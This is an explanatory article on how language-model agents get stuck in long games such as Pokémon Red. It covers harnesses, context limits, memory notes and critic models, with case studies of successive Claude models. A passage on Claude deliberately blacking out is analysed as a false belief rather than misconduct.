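# How language models get stuck in long games, and whether the same failures appear in other long tasks

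## How a language model plays a long game, and what counts as a stall

A language model is a program that takes in text, and now usually images, and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to a browser, a shop's ordering system or a games console, lets it act repeatedly and shows it the results. Agents do many short tasks well, but on long ones they sometimes *stall*, meaning that they keep acting for a long stretch without getting closer to the goal.

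The best-documented stalls come from the children's game *Pokémon Red*. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the game's eight badges, where earlier versions had got stuck near the start. The same model then spent days stuck in a single cave on a public stream. Such results go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, according to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, an account by people who had followed the stream. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake, using only raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids.

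### From screen to button

A language model plays a game through a *harness*, software that shows the model the situation, carries out its actions and stores its notes. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console.

One *step* is a round of reasoning followed by an action. The harness takes a screenshot and reads some values out of the game's memory, such as the character's location and the team's health. It sends these to the model along with the standing instructions, the model's notes and a record of recent steps. The model writes out its reasoning and finishes with a command. *The Blackout Strategy*, an essay on the Claude stream, gives an example in which the model sees the cursor on the move it wants and answers with an instruction to press A. Claude could also name a coordinate, and the harness would walk the character there. The harness passes the command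 to the emulator, then takes a new screenshot to start the next step. In early 2025 a paragraph of Claude's reasoning often led to one button press, and a run took tens of thousands of steps.

Setups differ in how much of the game they show the model as images. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a harness by Joel Zhang, an independent developer, that translated the screen into text because the model read Game Boy pixels poorly. Zhang removed the images for one part of the game, and the model played about as well as before.

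The model perceives nothing between screenshots. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, which draws on an interview with David Hershey, the Claude project's developer, points out that Claude could not see its character walking or hear it bump into a tree. Often the only sign of a wall is a second screenshot that looks like the first. Much of the evidence that an agent has made a mistake is similarly an absence of change.

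Any result, including a stall, therefore depends heavily on the particular harness as well as the model. *Research Notes*, an account of running three companies' models on *Pokémon Red*, describes the harness as making up for what the model lacks, including long-term memory and the ability to stay organised.

### Why the agent needs notes

The *context window* is the text and images the model can take into account at one moment. Its size is limited and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Every step adds reasoning, a command and a new view of the game, so a long run overflows the window many times. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change during play, so the model can use a discovery from step 500 only while the text recording it is in the window.

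Anthropic's developer documentation describes several ways to work within a limited context window. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary, which contains only what seemed important when it was written. *Clearing* drops old tool results that the agent could fetch again, but keeps a record that it requested them. In a game, fetching an old view again may mean walking back across the map. *Memory* consists of notes that the model writes for later use and stores outside the window.

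A larger context window alone does not remove the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in more than a million tokens, yet once its context grew well past 100,000, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. The paper *Gemini 2.5* calls this observation anecdotal. Good notes help, though some models benefit more than others. When Anthropic gave models a file-based memory in the card game *Slay the Spire*, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's.

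Some harnesses add a *critic*, a second model instance that periodically reviews the player's behaviour. The critic in Zhang's harness checked for hallucinations (invented facts). But it received the same context as the player, so a falsehood in the summaries reached both. *Gemini 2.5* names the critic as one source of the player's fixations.

An agent whose context has just been cleared is like a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones and may rely on a notebook. If the person wrongly wrote that the corner shop had closed, they will not remember yesterday's visit, which would have shown the mistake.

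The comparison between a language model and a patient with amnesia fails because each has abilities the other lacks. Henry Molaison (H.M.) lost the ability to remember daily events after brain surgery, but he could still learn. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* recounts that he built up a mental map of his house by walking from room to room each day. He also learned new motor skills, and over three days he got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, with no memory of having tried before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* warns against reading too much into this improvement, since H.M. received and used spoken instructions every time. An agent with fixed weights gains nothing comparable from going through a cave a hundred times, unless what it gains is in its text. But the model has word-for-word access to everything in its context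 window, which no patient has, and it was trained on many walkthroughs of the game.

### The rules that matter

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, which came out in Japan in 1996, are two versions of the same game, with the same plot. The player steers a character, seen from above, across a map of square tiles, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains a small team of them in battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, and with all eight badges can challenge the Elite Four and then the champion. Beating the champion completes the game.

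Along the way are caves and large buildings with several floors, which are laid out as mazes, and wild Pokémon interrupt the walking. Many routes stay shut until the player has the right item or move. Cut removes certain trees, Surf crosses water, Strength pushes boulders, and keys open particular doors. To use Cut, the player has to obtain the item that teaches it, catch a Pokémon able to learn it, put that Pokémon on the team and teach it the move. Getting past an obstacle therefore often starts in another town, and a player who correctly concludes that there is no path may still be able to open one.

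When every Pokémon on the team has fainted, the player *blacks out*. The player returns to the last Pokémon Center visited, which heals the team, and loses half their money but keeps their badges and items. The move Dig and the item Escape Rope also take the player out of a cave, but the player loses the progress made through it.

### Five patterns

In a simpler, hypothetical game, an agent must get into a locked lighthouse. The key is in a boathouse at the far end of the west beach.

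| Pattern | Definition | In the lighthouse game |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation loop | Repeated travel over the same places with nothing new learned | The agent walks from harbour to market to chapel and back forty times, past the same closed doors |
| Persistent false belief | A wrong belief about the situation that survives repeated contrary evidence | The agent takes a painted arch on the chapel wall for a tunnel, and still does after thirty attempts to walk through it |
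| Corrupted note | A stored note that is false, or a true and needed note that the agent has deleted or overwritten | The agent's file lists the west beach as searched and empty, though the agent saw only the near end |
| Goal fixation | Continued pursuit of an impossible, irrelevant or premature goal | The agent saves money for a boat, which no shop in the game sells |
| Failure to change strategy | Repeating an approach that has failed although untried ones are available | The agent asks the keeper to open the door, hears the same refusal and asks again, with most of the beach still blank on its map |

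In a navigation loop, the agent keeps returning to the same places. It may believe nothing false and circle only because it has no record of having been there before. The painted arch began as a misreading and became a persistent false belief when the agent held on to it through thirty failed attempts. A corrupted note is an error in the agent's stored files. An error in the current context may vanish the next time the context is cleared, but an error in a file comes back each time the agent reads it. Deleting a useful note can do as much harm as keeping a false one. A viewer commenting on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* recalled that Claude Opus 4.6 once noted what a certain floor switch looked like, found the note helpful in later puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying its memory.

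Goal fixation concerns what the agent is trying to achieve, and failure to change strategy concerns how it tries to achieve it. The agent that saves for a boat may vary its method, fishing one day and selling shells the next, but no method will get it the boat. The agent at the keeper's door has a sensible goal, but it keeps asking even though it knows that the door is locked.

One pattern easily produces another. For example, an agent might turn back after a few tiles of sand and write that the beach is empty. The harness then clears the context, leaving only the note. Two villagers mention the keeper's boathouse on the beach, but the agent trusts its note over the villagers, so the careless note has become a persistent false belief. With the beach ruled out, the agent infers that the way in must be by sea and makes a boat its goal. It searches the shops for one, then searches them again.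 Someone who starts watching at this point sees a navigation loop and may well blame the agent's sense of direction rather than the note.

Google uses the term *context poisoning* for false information about the game that spreads through the agent's goals and summaries, where it keeps guiding the agent's actions and can take a very long time to undo. If Gemini's habit of copying its own history in long contexts is general, a loop can also influence the plan, because each time the agent repeats the loop it adds another example to copy.

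### What does not count

There is no agreed number of steps after which a delay counts as a stall. Step counts are also hard to compare between harnesses, because some allow one button press per step and others allow a long sequence. Opus 4.7 could queue more presses in a step than its predecessors, and one commenter on its run suspected that it needed fewer steps than Opus 4.6 but more presses. Hours are hard to compare too, since they depend on how fast a model responds. It is safer to look within a single run and check whether the agent has reached or learned anything new. By that measure, an agent that searches ten empty rooms and correctly records them as empty has made progress.

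A model can play slowly and still play well. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water-type Pokémon. It then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against that type, until they had gained about 25 levels between them, and it won the rematch. The levels kept rising during the training, though it must have looked like endless repetition on the stream.

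A perception error that the agent soon corrects is not a stall either. Opus 4.7 was looking for a Pokémon Center and walked past the right building because the blue roof suggested a shop. When it found the real shop, it compared the two buildings using a screenshot it had saved and realized its mistake.

The hardest case to classify is a task that the agent's tools do not permit. In *Pokémon Blue*, Gemini landed on a tile of a sloping road that pushes the character south, and the tile's only exit was to the north. A human player could have escaped by pressing buttons quickly, but the harness's built-in delays ruled that out. Gemini tried walking, an Escape Rope, Dig and other approaches for four hours before turning to Fly, a move that carries the player to any town already visited. Four hours without progress fits the definition of a stall, but the obstacle was in the harness, and Gemini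 had changed strategy repeatedly, so the stall should not be attributed to a failure to do so.

### Four questions for every case

*What did the model believe or do?* Here, a model "believes" something if it wrote it in its reasoning or notes and acted accordingly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives a model's actions. In discussing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible reasoning, Anthropic said that models very often make decisions based on factors they don't mention. When a model's actions don't match what it wrote, the actions are the better guide.

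*What evidence was there against it?* Only evidence that reached the model counts. If viewers could see an exit that appeared in neither the model's images nor its text, the model's failure to use it shows a limit of perception or of the harness, and is little evidence of stubbornness.

The error behind a stall may be stored in the current context, a summary, a notes file, a list of goals or the critic's advice. It may also be in the weights, as when a model remembers a fact from a different version of the game. The location matters because clearing the context can remove an error stored only there, but not one in a file or in the weights.

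A stall may end because the agent reasons its way out, gets lucky or gets help from a person. Often a new model starts the game over instead, which makes the cause hard to isolate. For Opus 4.7's run, the developer added tools for enlarging parts of the screen and saving screenshots, and allowed longer button sequences. The critic used in earlier runs was already gone. Nobody has run the older models in the newer harness, so it is uncertain how much of the win came from the model rather than the harness.

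## Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Pokémon Red: days lost in the Mt. Moon cave

Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at *Pokémon Red* soon after releasing the model in February 2025. Between the first and second gyms, players must cross Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels, to reach Cerulean City. Claude took 78 hours to cross it in one run and about 69 in the next.

The fullest account is *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a March 2025 post with a long discussion under it. The post counts three runs, the first of which was little more than a test. Some viewers leave out the test and call the second run the first, so the same run can have different numbers in different accounts. In the post's numbering, the 78 hours belong to the second run and the 69 hours to the third.

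### The second run: out of the cave, then stopped by Bill

The post estimates that Claude took about 250 actions an hour. At that rate, the second run lasted 140 hours, more than half of them in Mt. Moon. Claude walked in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten and moved along solid walls looking for exits. It kept taking a wrong turn that was closer than the correct route.

Claude did get out of Mt. Moon, and it won its second badge in Cerulean City. It then needed to visit Bill, a character who lives north of the city. Until the player has met Bill, a policeman blocks the door of a burgled house in Cerulean, and the road south runs through that house. Claude never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. It circled the city, went back into the same buildings and wrote that the game might be broken. The stream's administrator said that some runs were simply cursed and asked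 viewers to vote on a reset. The run ended at about 35,000 actions.

One commenter remembers the ending a little differently. According to this commenter, Claude's notes were by then almost entirely false, both about how far it had got and about how to go on, and it was endlessly searching the southern wall of Cerulean City. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because the next city lies to the south and a player who doesn't know about Bill would look for the way there. Searching the wall could not have worked, since the road south opens only after the visit to Bill. The post also says that this run reached Vermilion City, the next city south, but for the same reason that is hard to reconcile with either account.

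### The third run: how one blackout became a belief

For the third run, the developers gave Claude a better memory. In the first stream, its notes had four fixed headings (current status, progress, objectives and inventory), according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blog post that reconstructs the harness. The new system had short-term and long-term text files that Claude could edit and archive. A regular viewer thought the change improved navigation, but it also gave Claude more room to store mistakes.

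The trouble began when Claude lost a battle in the cave, blacked out and woke at the last Pokémon Center it had used, which is just before the entrance. Claude mistakenly concluded that it was now on the far side of the cave. It added Mt. Moon to its list of achieved goals and deleted its notes on the route through the cave because it thought it would not need them again.

Claude had evidence against this, because every view of the game came with its location and coordinates. But outside the cave the place name was little help, since the road on both sides of Mt. Moon is called Route 4. A commenter traces the whole error to this shared name. Claude knew, correctly, that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, and it could see that it was on Route 4. It could have worked out which side of the cave it was on only from the coordinates. It may also have known from its training that the way to Cerulean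 goes through the cave, but its standing instructions were to rely on its notes over its own knowledge of the game.

Inside the cave, Claude correctly read its location as Mt. Moon. This should have shown it that its notes were wrong to list the cave as cleared. Instead, it trusted the notes, concluded that it had walked backwards, and tried to leave the way it had come in.

The critic missed the mistake and told Claude firmly that it had beaten Mt. Moon and could go straight on to Cerulean City. In the first stream, the critic checked the notes for inconsistencies, outdated entries and missing details. If it still worked that way, the deletion would have made its job much harder, because Claude had removed the half-finished directions through Mt. Moon that would have seemed inconsistent with an entry calling the cave cleared. *Research Notes*, by an anonymous developer, reports the same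 kind of failure with a similar harness. The critic occasionally picked up an invented fact from the player's conversation and passed it on, although on balance it helped more than it hurt.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. The post and Engadget both report the blackout, the false conclusion and the deleted notes, but their wording is so similar that Engadget may have relied on the post. The entry in the list of achieved goals, the critic's confirmation and the idea of having walked backwards all come from one viewer, who wrote about the episode while it was still going on. The commenter who blamed Route 4 independently describes Claude turning away from the exit to look for a road outside. The post records a defeat 25 hours into the cave, but it isn't clear whether this was the blackout that started the trouble.

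The belief also changed as the run went on. At first Claude thought it had come out on the far side of the cave. Later it described a route, which it called verified, from Route 4 back to Route 3 (the road it had arrived by), then to a northern part of Route 4 and on to Cerulean. Someone who had already passed the cave would have no reason to go back to Route 3, so by this point Claude seems to have believed there was a way around Mt. Moon. No such way exists, and Claude spent hours bumping into rock walls looking for one. The two beliefs contradict each other, but both kept Claude out of the cave.

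The commenter thought Claude had almost no chance of questioning the belief and might at best find the exit by accident. But Claude reached Cerulean City after about 69 hours. Another commenter credits the critic, which finally detected that Claude was in a loop, after which Claude decided to go through the cave. If that is right, the same component first confirmed the error and later helped to end it. A reviewer that reads the player's notes can detect that the same few events keep happening more easily than it can detect that a consistent story is false.

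### Losing on purpose

Before it got out, Claude began losing battles deliberately. When it found itself in the cave, it let its whole team faint so that the blackout would take it back to the Pokémon Center. It wrote a file describing this as a strategy and followed that file over its other notes. A viewer counted at least eight deliberate blackouts in a row, some of them when Claude had made good progress towards the exit.

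Engadget presents the blackouts as one of Claude's more novel solutions for escaping Mt. Moon. Viewers who had followed the run thought Claude wanted to escape only because it believed it had already gotten through the cave. *On Getting Unstuck*, a May 2026 essay about what people might learn from Claude's stalls, gives another version, in which Claude thought a blackout might send it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center. The essay relies partly on statements from Claude Opus 4.7, a later model with no memory of the run.

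At the time of the blackouts, Claude was trying to reach Cerulean City, as any player would at that point, but was wrong about where it was. Some people called the blackouts a sign of *misalignment*, meaning that the model was pursuing something other than what its makers wanted, but there is little evidence for this.

A blackout does get the player out of a cave, so the press account is right that the method worked in a narrow sense. But viewers' accounts suggest that Claude wrongly believed the Pokémon Center lay beyond the cave. If it had known that the center stood before the cave and wanted a fresh start with a healed team, it would probably have walked back in and tried the crossing again. If it thought the center lay beyond the cave, it would probably have looked outside for the road to Cerulean and treated any return to the cave as a mistake. According to viewers, Claude treated each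 awakening at the center as a success, looked outside, drifted back into the cave and lost on purpose again.

The text Claude wrote just before the first deliberate blackout would be better evidence, especially if it included where Claude expected to wake up. But written reasoning may leave out the real cause of a decision, so an experiment would be even better. The harness in the first stream saved the game, the notes and the conversation after every cycle. With such files, someone could restart Claude inside the cave several times with the entry listing Mt. Moon as cleared, and several times with that entry removed and the route notes restored. If Claude still lost on purpose after those changes, the false belief could not fully explain the behavior. Nobody seems to have tried this.

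A later episode shows why it would be worth trying. By spring 2025 Claude was trying to cross Mt. Moon again, this time with a Diglett that knew the move Dig. *Research Notes* counts more than 100 rounds in which Claude entered the cave, got stuck and dug its way back to the start. This undid its progress just as the blackouts had, yet nobody reports that Claude thought it had already cleared the cave. It may have had a general tendency to leave when it was stuck, which the false belief only made worse. (Gemini has blacked out on purpose in its own runs too.)

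### Was executive function the problem?

The post attributes these failures mainly to poor *executive function*, a term from psychology for the ability to hold several goals in mind, rank them and notice when a plan isn't working. Much of the argument comes from a friend of the author who had watched a lot of the stream. The friend argued that no memory system could help a model that saw something, decided at random that it had reached its goal and deleted its files about it. Claude could train its team or move forward, depending on its current goal, but not both at once. When the team was healthy it would fight a little, but it would forget about training once some of its Pokémon were hurt. It also failed to recognize when the team was too weak to go on and needed to turn back and train. The friend guessed that with a bit of human advice once an hour, Claude would have been about ten times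 further along.

Two observations in the comments support the diagnosis. Claude had noted that it had thoroughly checked a wall on the eastern side and found no way through, but it tried the wall again each time it came into view. It was also drawn to the places its notes mentioned most often, when it should have favored the unfamiliar ones to explore. On reaching a ladder it had rarely seen, it immediately decided to run back to one it had seen hundreds of times to find out where that one went. Bad memory doesn't explain the repeated attempts at the wall, because Claude had the note. The commenter's explanation was that Claude never got impatient.

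The friend also claimed that random button presses could finish the game, and that someone had done it. The author withdrew this claim after other commenters objected that random play would take absurdly long and could get permanently trapped. The author still thought Claude would have done better if it had explored more and spent less time reasoning carefully from short-sighted premises.

Anthropic's launch announcement described Claude 3.7 Sonnet very differently, calling it "super effective" at trying multiple strategies and questioning its assumptions. The claim makes more sense as a comparison with earlier models. David Hershey, who ran the project, told Engadget that the model would still act on a guess for hours, whereas its predecessors would have continued more or less forever. *Research Notes*, using nearly the same harness for each model, also found Claude better than Gemini 2.5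 Pro and OpenAI's o3 at occasionally discarding its own earlier claims. In one test, o3 got the position of some objects wrong by two tiles and looked for them in the wrong spot for hundreds of actions. Even so, Hershey doubted that 3.7 Sonnet would finish the game, according to The Information.

Other people put more of the blame on Claude's vision. The models in *Research Notes* mistook patches of open ground for buildings and tried to walk through obstacles that the harness had marked in red. Later in the game, Claude had to cut down a particular tree but couldn't tell it from the trees around it, a problem that planning could not have solved. According to *Research Notes*, this almost certainly ended the run being streamed at the time.

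Many stalls had more than one cause. After the visit to Bill, the player leaves Cerulean City through the back of the burgled house. Claude marked the house as explored in its notes without having seen the back half, and then failed to find the exit for days. The first mistake was perhaps one of perception, and it lasted because Claude had written it down. When Claude got through, it jumped down a ledge back into the city to speak to a character outside the gym. Issy van der Velde points out in *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red* that after dozens of hours in the city, Claude had almost certainly spoken to that character before.

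The harness was also part of the problem. Its creator had deliberately kept it simple, and one commenter thought that Claude planned fairly well from a clean context but lost its way as text piled up. This commenter proposed separate contexts for battles, navigation and long-term planning. Another replied that if people had to invent such support for each new task, success would be weak evidence of Claude's own intelligence. That is a fair reply if the aim is to measure the model, but Claude may still have had the ability to plan and been unable to use it in a cluttered context.

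Executive function is a reasonable description of what went wrong with Bill and with the blackouts, since neither error depended much on sight, but it is less convincing as an explanation. The term covers declaring a goal achieved too early, ignoring a correct note and never trying anything new, and a remedy for one of these may not help with the others. Better memory files, for example, helped Claude find its way but did not stop it from deleting what it needed. The post's author suspected that AI would need some new paradigm to get past such failures. Later Claude models did get past them, though, and *On Getting Unstuck* describes steady gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, with no clear turning point. The harness changed over the same period, so the win isn't conclusive, but it looks more like the result of several gradual improvements than of one new ability.

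### People get stuck too

The post opens by saying that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. A commenter objected that people also get stuck on trivial obstacles. At eight or nine, the commenter couldn't work out how to leave the first room of *Pokémon Red*, much as Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the first house. To leave, the player has to stand on a carpet and press the down button. The commenter believes so many children had this trouble that the remake, *FireRed*, made the carpet stick out a little.

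The commenter had found other players with similar stories. One mistook a forest's exit for a wall and wandered around inside. Another reached Mt. Moon, blacked out, thought the game was lost and deleted the saved file. Claude did something very similar in the same cave. The Information's reporter also got lost in Mt. Moon at age eight.

Someone who had helped to test games added that games aren't naturally intuitive. Studios watch where players get stuck and change the design until they don't, and nobody had done this for language models. Adults who rarely play games are often unable to get through the opening tutorial because they don't know the conventions. A person who is stuck can also ask a friend or look up the answer, but Claude couldn't.

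The post's author replied that people may get stuck, but they are much better at getting unstuck because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. Another commenter had played games as a child without understanding English, and had to learn what everything did by pressing buttons. Even then, the commenter said, after about five similar failures you start to think something is wrong and do something else. The objector partly conceded, saying that "worse than a 9 year old" would have been hard to complain about, but still guessed that Claude's executive function might be as good as a person's and that its weak visual memory caused most of its trouble.

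The post also compares Claude with the average person, who it says finishes the game in 26 hours. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* gives the same figure for *Pokémon Blue*, taken from How Long to Beat, a website that collects completion times from its users. SVG's *The Pokémon Game That Takes The Shortest Time To Beat* notes that such times are not scientifically accurate. They leave out everyone who gave up, and probably many slow players who didn't report their times. The post's author answered that Claude should be compared with keen players because it was committed to finishing and knew a great deal about Pokémon. That partly answers the objection, but the website also omits keen players who tried and failed.

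Still, the figure would have to be badly wrong to close the gap, because in the second run Claude spent three times as long in Mt. Moon as the website's users report for the entire game. Counting repetitions avoids comparing Claude's hours with a person's. Claude deliberately blacked out eight times in a row and repeated the same useless search after each blackout, and there is little like this in the childhood stories. The nearest case is in *On Getting Unstuck*, whose author was stuck in *Final Fantasy X* for years and repeatedly failed one puzzle even with a printed walkthrough, though presumably he or she wasn't playing for most of that time. A commenter on that essay thought Claude had some unusual deficiency that made it worse at this kind of problem than most small children.

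The objection shows that getting stuck is, by itself, little evidence of how a model differs from a person, and nobody had evidence of how a six-year-old would do. The author's reply is stronger on how long Claude took to drop a failed approach. One commenter wished for a stream of a six-year-old playing alone, without the internet or any other help. Records of children playing this way would be a better baseline than 26 hours, provided they included the children who gave up, because Claude had no way to stop playing.

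## Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 in Pokémon Red: longer stalls, then a win

The four Claude models after 3.7 Sonnet (Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) got no further into the story of *Pokémon Red*. All four failed to get past the same two places, the gym led by Erika and the underground Rocket Hideout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only three badges after more than 200,000 actions on the public stream, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a thread of updates on Pokémon runs.

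Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, got past both places. It won all eight badges and reached Victory Road, the cave before the Elite Four. It crossed Mt. Moon, where 3.7 Sonnet had been stuck for days, in about 1,000 steps. Viewers credited its progress to taking better notes and being better at noticing when events in its context were repeating. If Opus 4.5 wrote down how to do something, it could usually do it again.

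Even so, some of its own stalls lasted for weeks. It spent about 179,000 of its first 230,000 steps in four places. This was partly because it got further in the game, where the buildings are larger and their puzzles have more parts. The developer also didn't help the model when it was stuck, although he had made small changes to the harness over the year.

### Opus 4.5's four long stalls

A small tree blocks the way to Erika's gym, and the player has to remove it with Cut. Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking in a circle around the top of the gym. It tried to walk through walls. It knew that Cut had something to do with getting in, so it tried to cut through the gym's roof. This was both a navigation loop and a failure to change strategy, because Claude kept looking for an opening after many laps without finding one.

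The stall ended when Claude gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout, which players may do before the gym. It came back more than 13,000 steps later and found the tree almost at once. If a permanent note had said that the gym had no entrance, Claude would probably have made the same mistake again. The error was more likely in its plan at the time, which was to find an open path. The harness must have cleared the context many times in 8,000 steps, so summaries or a note of the current objective presumably preserved that plan until Claude switched tasks.

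The hideout has *spinners*, floor tiles with arrows that send the character sliding. At one spot the only way forward was over two arrows pointing left, but the elevator Claude wanted was to the right. Claude spent about 9,000 steps on this, standing at the spot dozens of times, and seems to have noticed the arrows on fewer than five visits. It also once mistook a grey wall for an elevator, and once a pair of tables, although it had seen the real elevator earlier.

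The elevator was the right goal, but Claude was wrong about how to get there, so this was another navigation loop rather than goal fixation. Claude kept looping because it assumed that the path must lead towards the target. The harness labelled spinners the same way as obstructions, which made the maze easier overall but may also have made these two arrows look like a dead end. It is unclear what finally got Claude to step on them.

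Silph Co. is an office tower full of locked doors. The Card Key that opens them lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 dismissed items on the ground as worthless and ruled them out as what it needed. It searched the tower's floors repeatedly for weeks. It rarely noticed the Card Key, and when it did, it often mistook the key for an unimportant character, even though the harness labeled people and items in small text. It eventually picked up the key, for no reason viewers could identify. By then it had spent just over 50,000 steps in the building, compared with 29,000 on the whole game before reaching it.

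This is the clearest persistent false belief of the four. Opus 4.6 also mostly ignored items, even in a new game with new notes, so the belief probably didn't come from a single bad note. The two models may have picked up the same habit in training, though viewers thought it was strongest in Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5 got out of the stall by luck, so it still held the belief afterward. In the Safari Zone, a large nature reserve, it collected the move Surf but left a set of gold teeth on the ground, though it had mentioned them earlier. The player trades the teeth for the move Strength, which is needed to get through Victory Road. A mistake like this might have ended an earlier model's run, but when Opus 4.5 realized what it was missing, it used its notes to go straight back. It had also searched the Safari Zone methodically, in only 8,000 steps, so the same model could search well or get hopelessly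 stuck depending on whether its assumptions were right.

The longest stall was in the Cinnabar Mansion, a ruined house where pressing a switch opens some barriers and closes others. The player is looking for the Secret Key, which unlocks the next gym. Opus 4.5 couldn't connect its presses with the changes in the barriers and kept writing down wrong conclusions, so the stall was mainly a case of corrupted notes. Accurate notes are unusually hard to keep in the mansion, because a passage recorded as open may close at the next press of a switch. A useful note has to include how the switches were set, and Opus 4.5 didn't understand them well enough to write one. It found the key after 112,000 steps, more than half the run up to that point, and the discovery looked like pure chance to the people watching.

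### Was it eyesight?

Opus 4.5 saw much better than 3.7 Sonnet had, but what it recognized seemed to depend on what it was looking for. It once walked past Erika's tree while searching for an open path, then spotted it on the way back a few minutes later, when it had given up the search. In the Rocket Hideout it mixed up spinners and green boxes when it was close to its goal, but had little trouble telling them apart elsewhere. Poor vision alone doesn't seem to explain these mistakes, because it should have caused them at about the same rate regardless of what the model was trying to do.

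One viewer compared this to *inattentional blindness*, in which people miss something obvious because they are focused on something else. In the best-known experiment, people watching a basketball game don't notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it. The comparison describes Claude's behaviour well, but nobody has looked inside the model to see whether the cause is similar.

Victory Road is a better test. The player has to push boulders onto switches in the cave floor, and the switches look slightly different from the ground around them. Opus 4.5 appeared unable to see them and had to guess where they were. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the developer restarted the game with it. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5, but was then stuck there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile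 it could reach. Later puzzles had too many tiles for this, and it began to doubt that there was a switch at all.

According to the write-up of the run, Opus 4.6 could not see the switch. Another viewer disagreed, reporting that Claude wrote that the tile looked different and guessed at what it might be. Claude often decided that the tile was an item and lost interest, and at other times called it floor decoration. Occasionally it said that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose.

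Taking the switch for an item is at least partly a visual mistake. A child who has got this far in the game has picked up dozens of items and knows what they look like, but Claude has to recognize them afresh unless its notes describe them. Calling the tile decoration is a different kind of mistake, because by then Claude had seen that the tile was unlike its neighbours and had sometimes confirmed that it was not an item. Claude was looking for a special place to put a boulder but didn't infer that the one odd tile within reach was the best candidate.

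Claude also failed to settle on finding the target before pushing anything, which is the right order. It sometimes said it should do this, but then it would notice a ladder or some walkable tiles and wander off, or go back to bumping into walls in case they hid invisible doors. Claude had written a description of a switch but later deleted it. Keeping it would have helped with both problems, since Claude would not have had to recognize the tile or guess its purpose again.

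Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it got through Victory Road, which is good evidence that vision mattered. Better vision seems to have made a nearly impossible cave passable, but progress was still slow. In one puzzle, Opus 4.7 had the switch's position both in its notes and in a saved screenshot, yet it took nearly a day to realize that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

Opus 4.7 may also have reasoned better than Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from its success how much vision contributed. A better test would be to return Opus 4.6 to the entrance to Victory Road with a text label on each switch. If it then solved the puzzles as quickly as Opus 4.7, its trouble was mostly visual. The labels may not help that much, though, because Opus 4.5 ignored the Card Key for weeks even though it was labeled.

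### Opus 4.7's win, and what had changed around it

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, after 325 hours. It needed a couple of attempts to beat the Elite Four and the champion. After narrowly losing to the champion, it bought healing items and revives (which wake a fainted Pokémon) before trying again, and it used one in the final battle. Earlier Claude models had often skipped simple preparations like this.

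Better notes probably helped, and Claude's notes had been improving for some time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the files of two earlier models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had 31 files, mostly recording what characters had said. Two of them were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures. In one entry, it recorded that a basement wall was solid at all 20 positions it had checked, and included the step number. Another entry contained the lesson Opus 4.5 had needed in the Rocket Hideout, which was to try every starting point in a spinner maze because different ones lead to different places.

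Opus 4.7 could also consult stored screenshots for things it had failed to write down. This helped a little, but the people who followed the run doubted that it decided the outcome. The zoom tool helped Claude read the arrows in the Rocket Hideout. The developer had presumably added the tool for Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 did not need it there.

One viewer thought it mattered more that Claude could now press A several times in one step during conversations and in menus. Wild Pokémon constantly interrupt the player in Victory Road, and Claude could run from them in fewer steps, which left more of its context for the puzzle.

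Besides the critic, the developer had removed hints about how to read the images and much of the general advice in the instructions. He had also lifted limits on memory files and button presses, which he had originally imposed to prevent mistakes. The harness now gave more help in some ways and less in others, so it is hard to say whether Opus 4.7 had an easier time overall.

Comparing how far the models got is therefore safer than comparing how many steps they took. Opus 4.7's step count overstates how well it played, because it used longer button sequences. The drop from roughly 200,000 steps with Opus 4.5 to 30,000 with Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence of better play, because the longer sequences came only with Opus 4.7. But each model had only one main run, and luck can add or remove tens of thousands of steps. Opus 4.5's total would have been much lower if it had picked up the Card Key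 on its first visit.

Opus 4.7 was lucky in at least one way, because it never taught Dig to any of its Pokémon. When it got the item that teaches the move, none of the Pokémon on its full team could learn it, and it later threw the item away to make room in its bag. Viewers considered Dig a curse after the trouble it had caused in Mt. Moon, and digging out of later caves also reset their puzzles.

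How much this helped is uncertain. Another viewer pointed out that Opus 4.7 wrote good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved several of them more than once, although it didn't need to. With those notes, digging out of Victory Road would have wasted time but probably would not have ended the run. Opus 4.5 or 4.6 would have lost more, because neither could reliably repeat a boulder puzzle it had solved by accident.

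### Giving up too early

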